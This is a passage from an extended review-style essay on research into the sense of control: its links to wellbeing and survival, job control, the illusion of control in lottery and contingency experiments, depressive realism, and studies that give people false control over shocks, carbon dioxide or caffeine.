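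Feeling controlled was more strongly linked to poor wellbeing in studies with more men. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that men may feel a greater loss of status when they enter a home. But this is weak evidence that women mind being controlled less, because it comes from comparing eight studies that also differed in other ways, and their evidence on feeling controlled showed signs of publication bias.

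Residents' own accounts show more clearly which kinds of control they want. They spoke of making their own beds, arranging their closets and having staff knock before coming in. Some complained that staff sent people to bed at six o'clock or refused to let them go to the toilet because they had gone too recently. In one study, all the residents who said they were satisfied had taken part in the decision to move into the home.

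Yet the residents did not want to do everything themselves. Some were glad to give up cooking, and one said, "of course I am dependent. And that is a feeling of safety". How comfortable they felt relying on staff depended a good deal on how the staff treated them. This may be why residents who felt more autonomous were also more willing to accept help. Another possible reason is that people who accept help easily find life in a home less restrictive.

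## Do people who feel in control live longer and happier lives?

People who feel in control of their lives tend to be happier, as do nursing-home residents who feel more autonomous. Surveys that follow thousands of people for years find that those who feel in control also tend to live longer. But these people are usually healthier, richer and better educated too, and they often have more real control, so researchers have to work out how much of the difference comes from the belief itself.

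### How surveys measure the feeling

In 1966 the American psychologist Julian Rotter published a questionnaire to measure locus of control. Each item offers two statements, and people choose the one they agree with more. In one item, the first statement is that people's misfortunes result from their own mistakes, and the second is that many misfortunes are partly due to bad luck. Lachman and colleagues object that this format treats internal and external control as opposites, although someone may think that effort and luck both matter a great deal.

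Most recent surveys use two newer scales, one for mastery and one for constraints. A typical mastery item is "I can do just about anything I really set my mind to", and a typical constraints item is "What happens in my life is often beyond my control". Researchers usually reverse the constraints scores and average all the answers to get an overall score for sense of control.

Some items also measure health and mood. People who can no longer climb stairs may truthfully disagree with "I can do the things that I want to do", and depressed people are likely to agree that they often feel helpless. Some of the link between sense of control and wellbeing may therefore come from asking about nearly the same thing twice.

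### Happiness and depression

One of the largest studies, *Sense of Mastery's Association with 56 Health and Well-Being Outcomes*, covered 207,919 people in 23 countries and territories. People with more mastery were doing better about a year later on 48 of the 56 outcomes. The links were strongest for psychological wellbeing and relationships, and minimal for outcomes such as employment. *Sense of Mastery Explains Social Patterning of Health* found a similar pattern, with coefficients of 0.24 for happiness and 0.18 for life satisfaction, but 0.09 for physical activity and −0.01 for smoking.

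A stricter test is whether people become happier or less happy after their sense of control changes. *The positive influence of sense of control* (2021) used three surveys of 12,998 Americans over 50, each four years apart. It compared people with a high and a low sense of control at the second survey, after allowing for their sense of control, personality and wellbeing at the first. At the third survey, those with a high sense of control had greater life satisfaction and less depression, hopelessness and loneliness. This design accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for events between the first two surveys. Losing a job in that time, for example, might make someone feel less in control and also make them unhappier years later.

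Wellbeing also seems to influence sense of control. *Mastering the canvas of life* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the same American survey to look for what preceded changes in sense of control. People who had become more cheerful, or felt a greater purpose in life, had a higher sense of control four years later.

### Survival before and after adjustment

One advantage of studying survival is that a person's mood cannot distort the record of their death. Most survival studies report a hazard ratio, which is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another. A ratio of 0.87 means the first group's death rate is 13% lower.

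Turiano, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Perceived Control Reduces Mortality Risk at Low, Not High, Education Levels*, followed 6,135 Americans aged 25 to 74 for 14 years, during which 570 died. Kozela, Pająk and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of perceived control on all-cause and cardiovascular disease mortality*, followed 27,249 people in Polish, Czech and Russian cities for about seven years, during which 2,377 died. Both teams recalculated the ratio after allowing for health, smoking and drinking.

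| Study | Comparison | Hazard ratio before allowing for health | Hazard ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turiano and colleagues | One standard deviation more control | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Kozela and colleagues, Czech and Polish men | Lowest fifth against highest | 2.65 | 1.71 |
| Czech and Polish women | Lowest fifth against highest | 2.75 | 1.63 |
| Russian men | Lowest fifth against highest | 1.35 | 1.03 |
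| Russian women | Lowest fifth against highest | 1.58 | 1.29 |

Both American figures allow for education, and the second applies to people of average education. This second figure does not differ reliably from 1, so the apparent benefit disappeared. Among Czechs and Poles, the adjustments removed more than half of the extra risk, but a substantial difference remained. The European "after" figures also allow for education, marital status and whether people had a job, but not for income.

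Neither column gives the true effect of feeling in control. The first overstates the benefit if illness makes people feel powerless. If feeling in control leads people to smoke less and stay well, the second understates the benefit, because it compares only people who are already equally healthy. Both studies measured health and sense of control at the same time, so they cannot show which came first.

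Other studies found that some of the link remained after adjusting for other factors. The review *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate* describes a study of 20,495 English adults in which each standard deviation increase in mastery was associated with an 18% lower death rate over five years, after adjusting for psychological distress. In a Dutch study of 2,829 older adults, each extra point on the mastery scale was associated with 6% lower odds of dying, even among people who rated their health the same.

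Feeling powerless (perceived constraints) may matter more for survival than feeling capable (mastery). Duan-Porter, Hastings and colleagues (2017), in *Control beliefs and risk for 4-year mortality in older adults*, adjusted for 12 established risk factors, including age, heart failure, smoking and difficulty walking. The quarter of people who reported the most constraints had 45% higher odds of dying within four years than the quarter who reported the fewest. The quarter with the most mastery had no lower odds of dying than the quarter with the least. But the 12 factors did not include people's own ratings of their health, which often reflect things a list of diagnoses leaves out.

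Adding beliefs about control also hardly improved the predictions. The model based on the 12 factors gave a person who died a higher risk than a person who survived 81.5% of the time. With beliefs about control included, it did so 81.7% of the time.

### Does a sense of control help the disadvantaged most?

Turiano and colleagues found that a strong sense of control was associated with longer life among less educated people, but not among people with a college degree. They found the same pattern when they compared people by wealth. They concluded that a sense of control can protect people against the effects of social disadvantage.

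Their figures support this less than they suggest. Before they adjusted for health, the hazard ratio for control was 0.90 at average education and rose by a factor of 1.12 with each standard deviation of education. For someone one standard deviation below average, it was therefore 0.90 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.80, a 20% lower death rate. After they adjusted for health, the same calculation gives 1.07 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.99. The effect of control still varied with education, but the benefit to less educated people had almost disappeared.

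The less educated people who felt in control may actually have had more control. Someone without a degree who owns a small business, for example, will probably report more control than someone without a degree who depends on casual shifts. The researchers checked that differences in wealth did not explain their result, but they did not measure how much say people had at work or at home.

### Which comes first?

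*Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 22,793 Americans, mostly over 50, for up to 12 years. The quarter with the strongest sense of control had a death rate 21% lower than the quarter with the weakest, after allowing for self-rated health, smoking, exercise and other factors. The paper does not list age or wealth among those factors, although it also analyses age groups separately.

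They then compared each person's first and last scores. The death rate was 42% lower among people whose scores had risen, and 81% higher among people whose scores had fallen, than among people whose scores had not changed. Li and colleagues say that this confirms a causal link, but people who are dying often lose control over their lives and know it. If failing health lowered the scores, one would expect most of the deaths to be among people whose scores had fallen, and 4,211 of the 5,027 were.

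*The positive influence of sense of control* is better evidence because it measured the change in control before it started counting deaths. People whose sense of control had become relatively high were less likely to die, have a stroke or develop lung disease, but no less likely to develop heart disease, cancer, diabetes or high blood pressure. The heart disease result is surprising, since Kozela and colleagues found that sense of control was more strongly linked to deaths from heart and circulatory disease than to deaths in general.

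Health also affects sense of control. Kim and colleagues found that people who became less able to do physical tasks had a slightly lower sense of control four years later, by about 0.09 standard deviations. New diagnoses of cancer, stroke or heart disease made no clear difference. What people can still do may matter more than which disease they have, and losing physical abilities is itself a loss of control. These effects are too small to explain much of the link between sense of control and survival, but measurements four years apart would miss an illness that lowered someone's sense of control for only a few months.

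*Perceived Control Across the Second Half of Life*, a study of 10,081 Germans by Drewelies, Wagner and colleagues, also found that people with several illnesses or physical limitations felt less in control. After 70, sense of control fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation per decade, but illness at the start of the study did not clearly predict how fast it fell. The study's questions came from a scale designed to measure hope, so the answers may partly reflect optimism.

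Week-to-week changes in perceived control may matter as well. Lachman and colleagues describe a study in which older adults rated their control every week for seven months. The variation in a person's ratings predicted death over the next five years better than their average rating did. Unstable health could explain this, since someone who is often ill will have good weeks and bad weeks.

Genes are another possible common cause. They affect health and, as Kim and colleagues note, they also influence sense of control. Researchers could test this by checking whether, in pairs of identical twins, the twin who feels more in control lives longer. Almost a third of the people in the survey that Turiano and colleagues used were twins, but the researchers did not compare twins with each other. They only checked that their result held when they randomly dropped one twin from each pair.

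The best way to establish the direction of causation is to change people's beliefs and see what happens. *Perceived Control Over Aging-Related Declines* (Lachman, 2006) describes a trial with 434 older adults who were afraid of falling. Researchers randomly assigned some to a programme that challenged beliefs such as "I am too old" and taught exercises for strength and balance. The others learned about the risks of falling and watched a video. People who completed the programme felt more in control of falling and moved about better than the comparison group, but they had no fewer falls over the next year.

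The programme shows that beliefs about control can change in later life. It does not isolate the effect of those beliefs, because the exercises could have improved people's mobility. It was also not designed to detect an effect on survival. The Connecticut nursing-home experiment recorded deaths, but too few to show whether the talk about responsibility prolonged life.

### Control at work

Research on jobs comes closer to measuring real control. Robert Karasek proposed in 1979 that work is most harmful when it combines heavy demands with little say over how to meet them, which is known as job strain. In questionnaires based on his model, people report how much say they have over how and when they do their work, rather than how they feel about life in general.

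The best-known evidence comes from Whitehall II, a study of about 10,000 British civil servants. In 1997 its researchers reported that those with little control at work were more likely to develop heart disease. The link held whether the civil servants or their personnel managers rated the level of control, so a gloomy outlook among the workers could not fully explain it. The researchers also attributed much of the gap in heart disease between high and low grades to low control.

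Critics replied that low-grade jobs differ in many other ways. *Socioeconomic Status and Subclinical Coronary Disease in the Whitehall II Epidemiological Study* examined 528 of the civil servants. Those in lower grades had less control at work, but they also had more money worries, fewer social contacts, more hostility and less optimism. Class and job control are hard to separate elsewhere too. In *Occupational Class Differences in Trajectories of Working Conditions in Women*, class explained about 30% of the differences in job control between women.

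Adjusting for class does not settle whether control matters, because the adjustment removes a real effect if low-grade jobs harm people by offering little control. Without it, though, harm caused by low pay can be mistaken for an effect of low control. Estimated effects tend to shrink after the adjustment. For example, the review *Job strain and effort–reward imbalance as risk factors for type 2 diabetes* lists a Whitehall II analysis that adjusted for employment grade and found no clear link between job control and diabetes in either sex.

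*Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* followed 1.66 million Danish employees and estimated job strain from their occupations. Heart disease was 16% more common among people in high-strain jobs, or 10% after allowing for household income. Chance is not a plausible explanation in a study this large, but differences in education or habits could explain the result. Job strain also combines low control with high demands, so the 10% does not measure the effect of control alone.

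A 2026 review, *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, pooled 21 studies of job strain and found a higher overall risk of the disease. Only 7 of the 32 estimates were statistically significant, and there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Pooled results suggest that people with low job control have a 21% higher death rate from all causes after minimal adjustment, but only a 5% higher rate after fuller adjustment.

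Control may matter mainly when work is demanding. *Job stressors more likely to cause declines in mental health and death* (Dolan, 2020) describes research by Erik Gonzalez-Mulé that linked demanding work to worse mental health and earlier death mainly among people with little control. This finding fits Karasek's model.

### Where the link weakens or reverses

People in different countries have very different beliefs about control. Lachman cites a 2002 poll of 38,000 people in 44 countries, in which about 65% of Americans disagreed that forces outside people's control mostly determine success, compared with about 10% of Bangladeshis. These answers may reflect culture, but they may also accurately describe how much a person's efforts can achieve in each country.

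The benefits of feeling in control also seem to vary between countries. In the 23-country study, mastery predicted a wider range of good outcomes in countries with better health, education and living standards (a correlation of 0.81) and in more individualistic countries (0.86). Rich countries tend to be individualistic, so it is hard to tell whether living conditions or individualism matters. If the researchers counted statistically significant results, mastery would also appear to predict more outcomes in countries with larger samples.

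In 2013, Cecilia Cheng and colleagues pooled studies from 18 cultural regions and found that an external locus of control was less strongly linked to anxiety in collectivist societies than in individualistic ones, but its link to depression was about the same in both. People who expect family or community to shape their lives may worry less about not controlling everything themselves, though this doesn't mean they are content to feel powerless.

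In Kozela's study, sense of control did not predict survival in Russia after the researchers adjusted for other factors. They suggest that Russians may understand the questions differently. Another possibility is that personal effort made less difference to survival there. But the contrast with the Czechs and Poles was statistically clear only for men, and among women it could easily have been chance.

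There may be a similar difference within the United States. In a study of about 1,500 people aged 65 and over, a sense of control predicted longer life among white but not Black participants (Thomas, 2016, *Race impacts how our perceptions about control over life influences mortality*). Discrimination might prevent Black Americans from getting the same results from the same sense of control. Turiano and colleagues could not properly test for a racial difference, because only 40 of the people who died in their study were not white.

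People who believe strongly that they are in control can do worse when they face something they cannot change. Lachman cites a study of recent widows in which those who felt more control over the support they got from others adjusted less well in the first four months. They may have expected more of their friends, or of themselves, than was possible. Lachman suggests that a sense of control might still help widows in the longer run by helping them adapt their goals, but the study was too short to test this.

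### What could belief do without real control?

People who feel in control may live longer partly because they look after themselves. In *Sense of Control and Cognitive Aging*, Merin, Schiloski and Lachman (2025) linked sense of control to changes in memory, physical functioning and chronic illness over nine years. A score that combined blood pressure, diet, exercise, sleep, stress and relationships helped to explain these links. In a simpler example that Lachman describes, 335 adults tried to remember a list of 30 words. Middle-aged and older people who felt more in control of their memory were more likely to group the words into categories, such as fruit or flowers, which helped them remember more.

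In such cases the belief helps because the action works. Confidence that leads someone to exercise would not prolong their life if exercise had no effect on health. A person whose actions changed nothing therefore could not get this part of the benefit, even if they felt in control.

Belief alone could still help by making people calmer or more hopeful. It probably makes them somewhat happier, since the links with happiness are the strongest, although mood and real circumstances explain some of them. Nobody has shown that belief alone makes people live longer. The Czechs and Poles who felt least in control still had a death rate 60–70% higher than those who felt most in control, after all the adjustments. But that gap also includes the effects of any illness the researchers missed and of the real control they did not measure. In the American study, no benefit remained for people of average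 education.

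## How easily do people believe in control they do not have?

Surveys can't show how many people who feel in control are mistaken, because researchers rarely know how much control anyone really has. Experimenters therefore use a lottery or a coin toss, where real control is zero, and ask people how much they think they have. For decades, textbooks reported that people claim control in such situations after very little encouragement. Newer experiments suggest that this illusion of control is less common than that, and that it depends on what people already believe and how often they succeed.

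### Langer's lottery tickets

Ellen Langer, who later ran the Connecticut nursing-home experiment with Judith Rodin, published the first studies of the illusion of control in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best known one. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven workers chose their own ticket, and 26 were given one that matched a ticket somebody else had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Workers who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although all the tickets were equally likely to win.

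Langer thought that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features that matter in games of skill. The four features she identified were choice, involvement, familiarity and competition. A chess player benefits from choosing her own moves, thinking about them for longer, knowing the opening and facing a weak opponent, but none of this helps in a lottery.

In another study, Langer tested the effect of involvement. Some people learned their ticket's three numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned them all at once. She then offered everyone a ticket in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Those who had learned their numbers gradually were more confident of winning, and 64% of them kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

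The prices in the first study are weaker evidence, because people may value a ticket for reasons other than its chance of winning. They may like the player on it, or expect to feel terrible if they sell a ticket they chose and it then wins.

Kühberger and colleagues tried four times to reproduce the effect of choice and failed each time, according to a 1995 paper that the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). They suspected that other failures had gone unpublished. But Wohl and Enzle (2002), in *The deployment of personal luck*, found that choice made people feel luckier and more likely to win.

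### Does choosing create the illusion?

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports the largest test, with 17 preregistered experiments and 10,825 people. In the first seven experiments, participants either picked their own lottery numbers or colours or received random ones. Those who picked did not feel more likely to win and did not bet more money, even when the odds were ambiguous. In two further experiments, participants chose or received one of several identical-looking chocolates. Those who chose did not expect to enjoy theirs more, and when they ate real chocolates they were no more satisfied. Another 152 people could choose a chocolate themselves or let chance pick it, and 69% left it to chance.

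To check that their questions and bets were sensitive enough to detect an effect of choice, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which some participants could improve their odds by choosing well. Those participants bet 25 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for people who got a random number. When all the numbers had the same odds, both groups bet 18 cents.

An apparent illusion did emerge when participants estimated probabilities. They saw three identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar. People who chose a box put its chance of winning at 35.6% on average, and those given a random box put it at 32.1%. This looks like Langer's effect, but it could also arise if some people already believed that one box was luckier.

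Suppose 75 of every 100 people think the three boxes are equally likely to win, while the remaining 25 think the middle box has a 50% chance and each of the other two has a 25% chance. Those 25 will all take the middle box if they can choose, but only about a third of them will get it if chance decides.

| | Estimate by the 75 who think the boxes are equal | Average estimate by the 25 who favour the middle box | Average for everyone |
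|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their box | 33.3% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Got a random box | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The choosers are more confident by about four percentage points, although choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs.

Researchers can test whether choosing changes beliefs by comparing the rating each person gives to the box they think is most likely to win, whether or not it is theirs. In the example, this rating averages 37.5% in both groups. If choosing created an illusion, the average would be higher among people who had just chosen.

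Klusowski and colleagues made this comparison in their last two experiments, and choosing a box did not raise the estimate for the top-rated box in either. In the first, people who did not yet have a box gave their top-rated box an average chance of 39.9%, compared with 38.4% among people who had chosen a box and 39.7% among people who had received one at random. In the second, the averages were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%. About a third of participants in one experiment and a quarter in the other gave the boxes unequal odds, although the instructions said the odds were equal.

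Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave unequal odds was 22.0% after choosing a box, 22.2% after receiving a random one and 20.7% before having a box. Comparing choosing a box with receiving a random one, they calculated that their results were 50 times more likely if choosing made no difference than if it did. Comparing choosing with having no box yet, they were 22 times more likely.

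Superstition was a much better predictor. People were more likely to give unequal odds if they agreed with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny". After allowing for superstition, the odds of answering this way were 78% higher for people with the most serious gambling problems than for non-gamblers, but about a third lower for recreational gamblers.

Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little by itself, but they question whether Langer ever claimed otherwise. Lottery players choose family birthdays because they already think these numbers are special. Clark and Wohl see choice as one of several things that can strengthen a belief that the game involves more than chance.

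This is partly a disagreement about words. Someone who thinks the middle box is luckier, and is free to take it, believes that their choice affects their chance of winning. That belief is an illusion of control, whether or not being offered the choice caused it. The experiments suggest that a sizeable minority of people have this illusion, and that offering a meaningless choice doesn't produce it in everyone else.

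But these were single games with small prizes and little involvement, and neither team tested the other features Langer identified. Chodzyńska and Polak (2020), in *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, tested one of these, familiarity, and failed to replicate its effect. They also found that telling people the odds weakened the illusion without removing it, so the people in the box experiments may have been less prone to it than ordinary lottery players.

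### The button and the light

People outside the laboratory usually have to work out for themselves how much control they have. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson studied how well students do this in four experiments published in 1979. On each trial, a student chose whether to press a button, then saw whether a green light came on. Afterwards, the student rated how much control they had over the light.

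Suppose the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not the student presses, and the student presses on 28 of 40 trials.

| | Light came on | Light stayed off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Did not press | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The light came on 21 of the 28 times the student pressed the button and 9 of the 12 times they did not. The contingency is the difference between these two rates, 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the student has no control. But a student who compares only the counts, 21 and 9, without allowing for how often they pressed, will conclude that the button works.

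The example also shows why frequent success can mislead people. If the light came on only 25% of the time, the student would see it follow a press 7 times instead of 21, and might be less convinced that pressing worked. Pressing more often would also produce more coincidences. A student who pressed every time would have no evidence about what happens without a press, like people who always press the "door close" button in a lift.

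Alloy and Abramson found that students who were not depressed overestimated their control over a light when it came on often or when they wanted it to come on, for instance because it won them money. They underestimated their control when they had some but the outcome was unwelcome. Depressed students were surprisingly accurate in all four experiments. This counted against the theory of learned helplessness, which implied that depressed people would underestimate their control even when they had some.

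### Are depressed people more accurate?

Alloy and Abramson's results led to the depressive realism ("sadder but wiser") hypothesis. Later studies gave it much less support. In 2012, Moore and Fresco pooled 75 studies of 7,305 people and found that depressed people were more realistic by only 0.07 standard deviations. Depressed and non-depressed people were both too optimistic on average, though depressed people were less so. The difference was smaller in studies that could compare people's judgments with an objective standard (0.03 standard deviations) than in those that could not (0.15).

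*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), a newer and larger analysis, found a small effect in the opposite direction. Across 151 samples with 33,043 people, depressed people's judgments were less accurate overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. However, depressive realism was more likely in tasks about control or contingency, so the original finding might still hold for those judgments. Distortion was more likely in people with severe clinical depression.

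Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated one of the 1979 experiments and did not find that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control more accurately. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy replied that they had repeated only the second of the four experiments, which had the least robust findings. She added that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions, and that it "simply isn't true" that depressed people see the world more accurately in general.

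The reply is reasonable, since one failed replication doesn't refute four experiments, but it is also a concession that the popular version of the idea is wrong. The effect may also occur only under narrow conditions. In *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments*, mildly depressed students showed it only when the task gave them an explicit choice between pressing and not pressing.

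Depressed people may also be right about having no control for the wrong reason. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) tested psychiatric patients with major depression. When they had no control, they were less likely than other people to claim it, but largely because they thought the desired outcome had occurred less often. When they did have control, they underestimated it. Someone who always gives low ratings will seem accurate when the right answer is zero, so a fair test of depressive realism has to include tasks where people have real control.

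Cobbs, in a thesis held by the University of North Texas, tested clinically depressed people and others at different levels of control and found no difference in how accurately they judged it. Cobbs suggests that mildly depressed people may judge control more accurately than either non-depressed or clinically depressed people. That would reconcile these results with those of Alloy and Abramson, whose depressed participants were students, not psychiatric patients.

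The evidence is even weaker for predictions about the world at large. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, describes a study in which depressed people forecast events less accurately because their predictions strayed further from how often such events usually happen, especially when the events were rare.

### People also overlook control they have

If people have no control, the only mistake they can make is to overestimate it. Suppose half of them correctly rate their control at 0 out of 100 and the other half guess 20, so the average is 10. Uncertainty alone could produce this apparent illusion of control, because nobody can balance the high guesses by answering −20. If people have complete control, the same uncertainty pushes the average down, for example to 90 if half answer 100 and half answer 80.

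Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, varied how much control people had and tested how accurately they judged it. The levels were 0%, 15%, 85% and 100%, according to Collins's (2016) blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control*. People with little or no control tended to overestimate it, but those with a great deal underestimated it. Gino and colleagues concluded that people simply make imperfect estimates of their control.

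There is reason to treat these data with care. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud, which she has denied. Don Moore states on Many Co-Authors' page for *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* that Gino handled all the paper's data files. He and others have since repeated the second of its three studies and obtained largely the same results.

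Cobbs's thesis provides independent support, since its participants also overestimated low control and underestimated high control. The patients with major depression underestimated real control too, although their depression may have been the cause.

In daily life, underestimating control could do as much harm as overestimating it. A gambler who believes in a winning system loses money, but someone who wrongly thinks a complaint or an application would achieve nothing may never make it. The second mistake is also harder to discover, because a person who doesn't act gets no evidence that acting would have worked.

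Uncertainty can't explain the whole illusion, however. People without control claim more of it when the light comes on often, which *The sad truth about depressive realism* calls the outcome-density effect. If uncertainty were the only cause, they should make the same mistake whether the light came on 25% or 75% of the time. Cobbs found that both depressed and non-depressed people seemed to base their ratings on how often they succeeded, not on how much control they had.

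### Early wins and frequent wins

The order of successes may matter as well as their number. In 1975, Langer and Jane Roth had students guess the results of 30 coin tosses, and fixed the results so that every student was right exactly 15 times. Students who were right mostly at the start thought they were better at guessing than students who were right mostly at the end or evenly throughout.

*Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment online with 289 people and found a smaller effect. Compared with late winners, early winners remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses and expected to make about 5.7 more in the next 100 tosses. They also rated their ability to predict tosses 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Only the difference in remembered guesses met the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The two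 groups gave almost identical answers when asked how much they would improve with practice.

Memory could explain much of this effect. An extra 1.5 correct guesses in 30 is the same rate as 5 in 100, so early winners who expected to continue at the rate they remembered would predict nearly all of the 5.7 extra successes. They would be wrong to expect a run of luck to continue, but they might not think of it as skill. Earlier findings also conflict, and *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* notes that researchers disagree about whether early or late wins do more to create the illusion.

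Slot machines combine frequent wins with something for the player to do. Clark and Wohl describe machines that let players bet on more lines at once, which makes small wins more frequent but does not change the overall rate of return. Other machines have a button that stops the reels. The machine has already determined the result when the player presses it, but many gamblers who win after pressing it feel strongly that they caused the win.

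Clark and Wohl also report that the tendency may extend beyond gambling. In one experiment, people with gambling problems saw cases of patients who had or had not taken an imaginary medicine, and overestimated how well it worked. Other researchers reduced the illusion of control in similar tasks by encouraging people to think analytically. In the button task, thinking analytically would mean leaving the button alone often enough to see whether the light still came on.

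## Does a false belief in control do as much good as real control?

A gambler who thinks that pressing a button stops the reels in the right place is mistaken, but the belief may still make them calmer or happier. To test whether such beliefs help, experimenters have to give some participants a false belief in control while exposing everyone to the same events. They have tried this with electric shocks, carbon dioxide and caffeine.

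### Shocks, gas and a fake antidote

In 1970, Geer, Davison and Gatchel asked 40 people to react as soon as they felt a shock. The first ten shocks lasted six seconds. The experimenters then told half the people that reacting faster would shorten the shocks, and told the others only that the shocks would be shorter. In fact, every later shock lasted three seconds, however fast anyone reacted.

People who thought they were shortening the shocks had smaller jumps in skin conductance when a shock began, and fewer spontaneous jumps, than the other group. Both groups did the same task and expected shorter shocks, so neither explains the difference. But the false belief had unusually good support, because the shocks did get shorter just when people started trying to shorten them.

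Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow ran a harsher test in 1989. Twenty patients with panic disorder, who have sudden attacks of intense fear, breathed air containing 5.5% carbon dioxide for 15 minutes. This makes people breathless and can set off an attack. The experimenters told all the patients that they could reduce the carbon dioxide by turning a dial on their chair whenever a light was on, but the dial did nothing. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten.

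Patients who believed they had control reported fewer and milder symptoms, less anxiety and fewer catastrophic thoughts, and were significantly less likely to report a panic attack. But the other patients also knew about the dial, and spent 15 minutes waiting for a light that never came on, so some of the difference may come from their frustration. Comparing both groups with a third that had never been told about a dial would have shown how much.

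*Disorder Relevant or Disorder Specific*, by Lewin, Salkovskis and colleagues (2025), still cites this experiment as evidence that an illusion of control reduces panic. But a larger study from 1999, *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation*, found no such benefit. Its 37 patients watched one of three videos before breathing carbon dioxide. One video gave basic instructions, one reassured them that the procedure was safe, and one explained how to use a dial that really reduced the gas. The patients panicked about equally often whichever video they saw, although reassurance made them feel less breathless.

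Taken at face value, the two studies suggest that a fake dial prevents panic and a real one doesn't, which is hard to believe. The later study was more careful, because the people who judged whether a patient had panicked didn't know which video the patient had seen. But it had only about a dozen patients per video and a reported 53% chance of detecting the effect being tested. Conflicting results are common in this field. Averill (1983), looking back on a review of control and stress from ten years earlier, noted that control sometimes reduced stress, sometimes increased it and sometimes made no difference.

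Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996), in *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding to Caffeine*, screened more than 7,000 students and chose 72 without panic disorder who had either unusually high or unusually low fear of bodily signs of anxiety, such as a racing heart. Each drank about as much caffeine as there is in four cups of coffee. Half also received a supposed antidote, which they could take if they felt too uncomfortable but were asked to avoid if possible. None of them took it. The other half were told that the effects would probably last several hours.

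| Average score for panic symptoms | Before caffeine | 75 minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful students with the antidote | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Fearful students without it | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| Unafraid students with the antidote | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Unafraid students without it | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The antidote seems to have helped only the fearful students, though the difference between its effect on them and on the others was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). It worked much like the real but unused switch in the noise experiments. The warning about several hours of discomfort may also have alarmed the students who had no antidote. Only three students had a panic attack, and two of them had the antidote beside them.

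False beliefs can also do harm. Lewin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gagné and Radomsky pretended to record students' brain activity, then told some of them that they were at high risk of losing control over their thoughts and behaviour. These students checked their work more often in a typing task than students who were told their risk was low. So a false belief in control may help partly by removing a frightening belief.

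### What an illusion cannot supply

None of the experiments with false control included a group with real control. They suggest that false control can be better than none, but they do not show whether it is as good as real control.

A false belief in control probably does as much good as real control for a short time, at least for how people feel. A perfect illusion of control gives people the same evidence as real control, so they have no reason to feel different. Differences should appear later, in what happens to them and what they learn.

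The fake dial made Sanderson's patients calmer but did not reduce the carbon dioxide they breathed, as a working dial could have. Being calmer was an improvement only because the gas was not dangerous. If it had been poisonous, the frightened patients would have had a better chance of saving themselves, because they had more reason to take off the mask or call for help.

People also learn from control that works. Someone with a real dial finds out how far to turn it and may handle the next device better, while someone with a fake dial learns either nothing or a false rule. Some lasting benefits might not depend on real control. Activating the prefrontal cortex during shocks protected rats that had no control over them, but nobody has shown that a false belief in control has the same effect in people.

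### Taylor and Brown's case for positive illusions

Two psychologists made a much broader claim about false beliefs. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, challenged the view, then widely held in psychology, that mentally healthy people see themselves and the world accurately. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most healthy people overrate themselves, their control over events and their future.
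2. People who are mildly depressed or have low self-esteem do this less.
3. Apart from accuracy itself, the usual signs of mental health are being contented, caring about others, and doing productive or creative work.
4. Positive illusions help people to achieve these things.
5. Mental health therefore does not require accuracy, and often benefits from illusion.

The first premise is enough for half of the conclusion, because accuracy can't be necessary for health if most people are both healthy and biased. But a bias can be common without being useful, so the other half, that illusions do good, depends on the fourth premise.

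Taylor and Brown support the first premise partly by pointing out that most people rate themselves above average, which they call logically impossible. It is possible if "average" means the mean. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the mean is one each, and nine of the ten are better than average. Still, this can't easily explain why people also think they are kinder or more sincere than most. The first premise now looks weaker for control than it did in 1988, because later experiments found that people also underestimate their control when they have a lot of it.

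The fourth premise has a different weakness. Taylor and Brown cite evidence that people who believe they have control are happier, try harder and persist for longer, but much of it doesn't show that the belief was false. In one of their examples, people with a strong desire for control persisted longer at a difficult task and also had more realistic goals. Such findings suggest that confidence helps, but confidence can be accurate. Taylor and Brown acknowledge that many of the links are correlational and that laboratory experiments are too short to reveal long-term harms.

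### The objections and the reply

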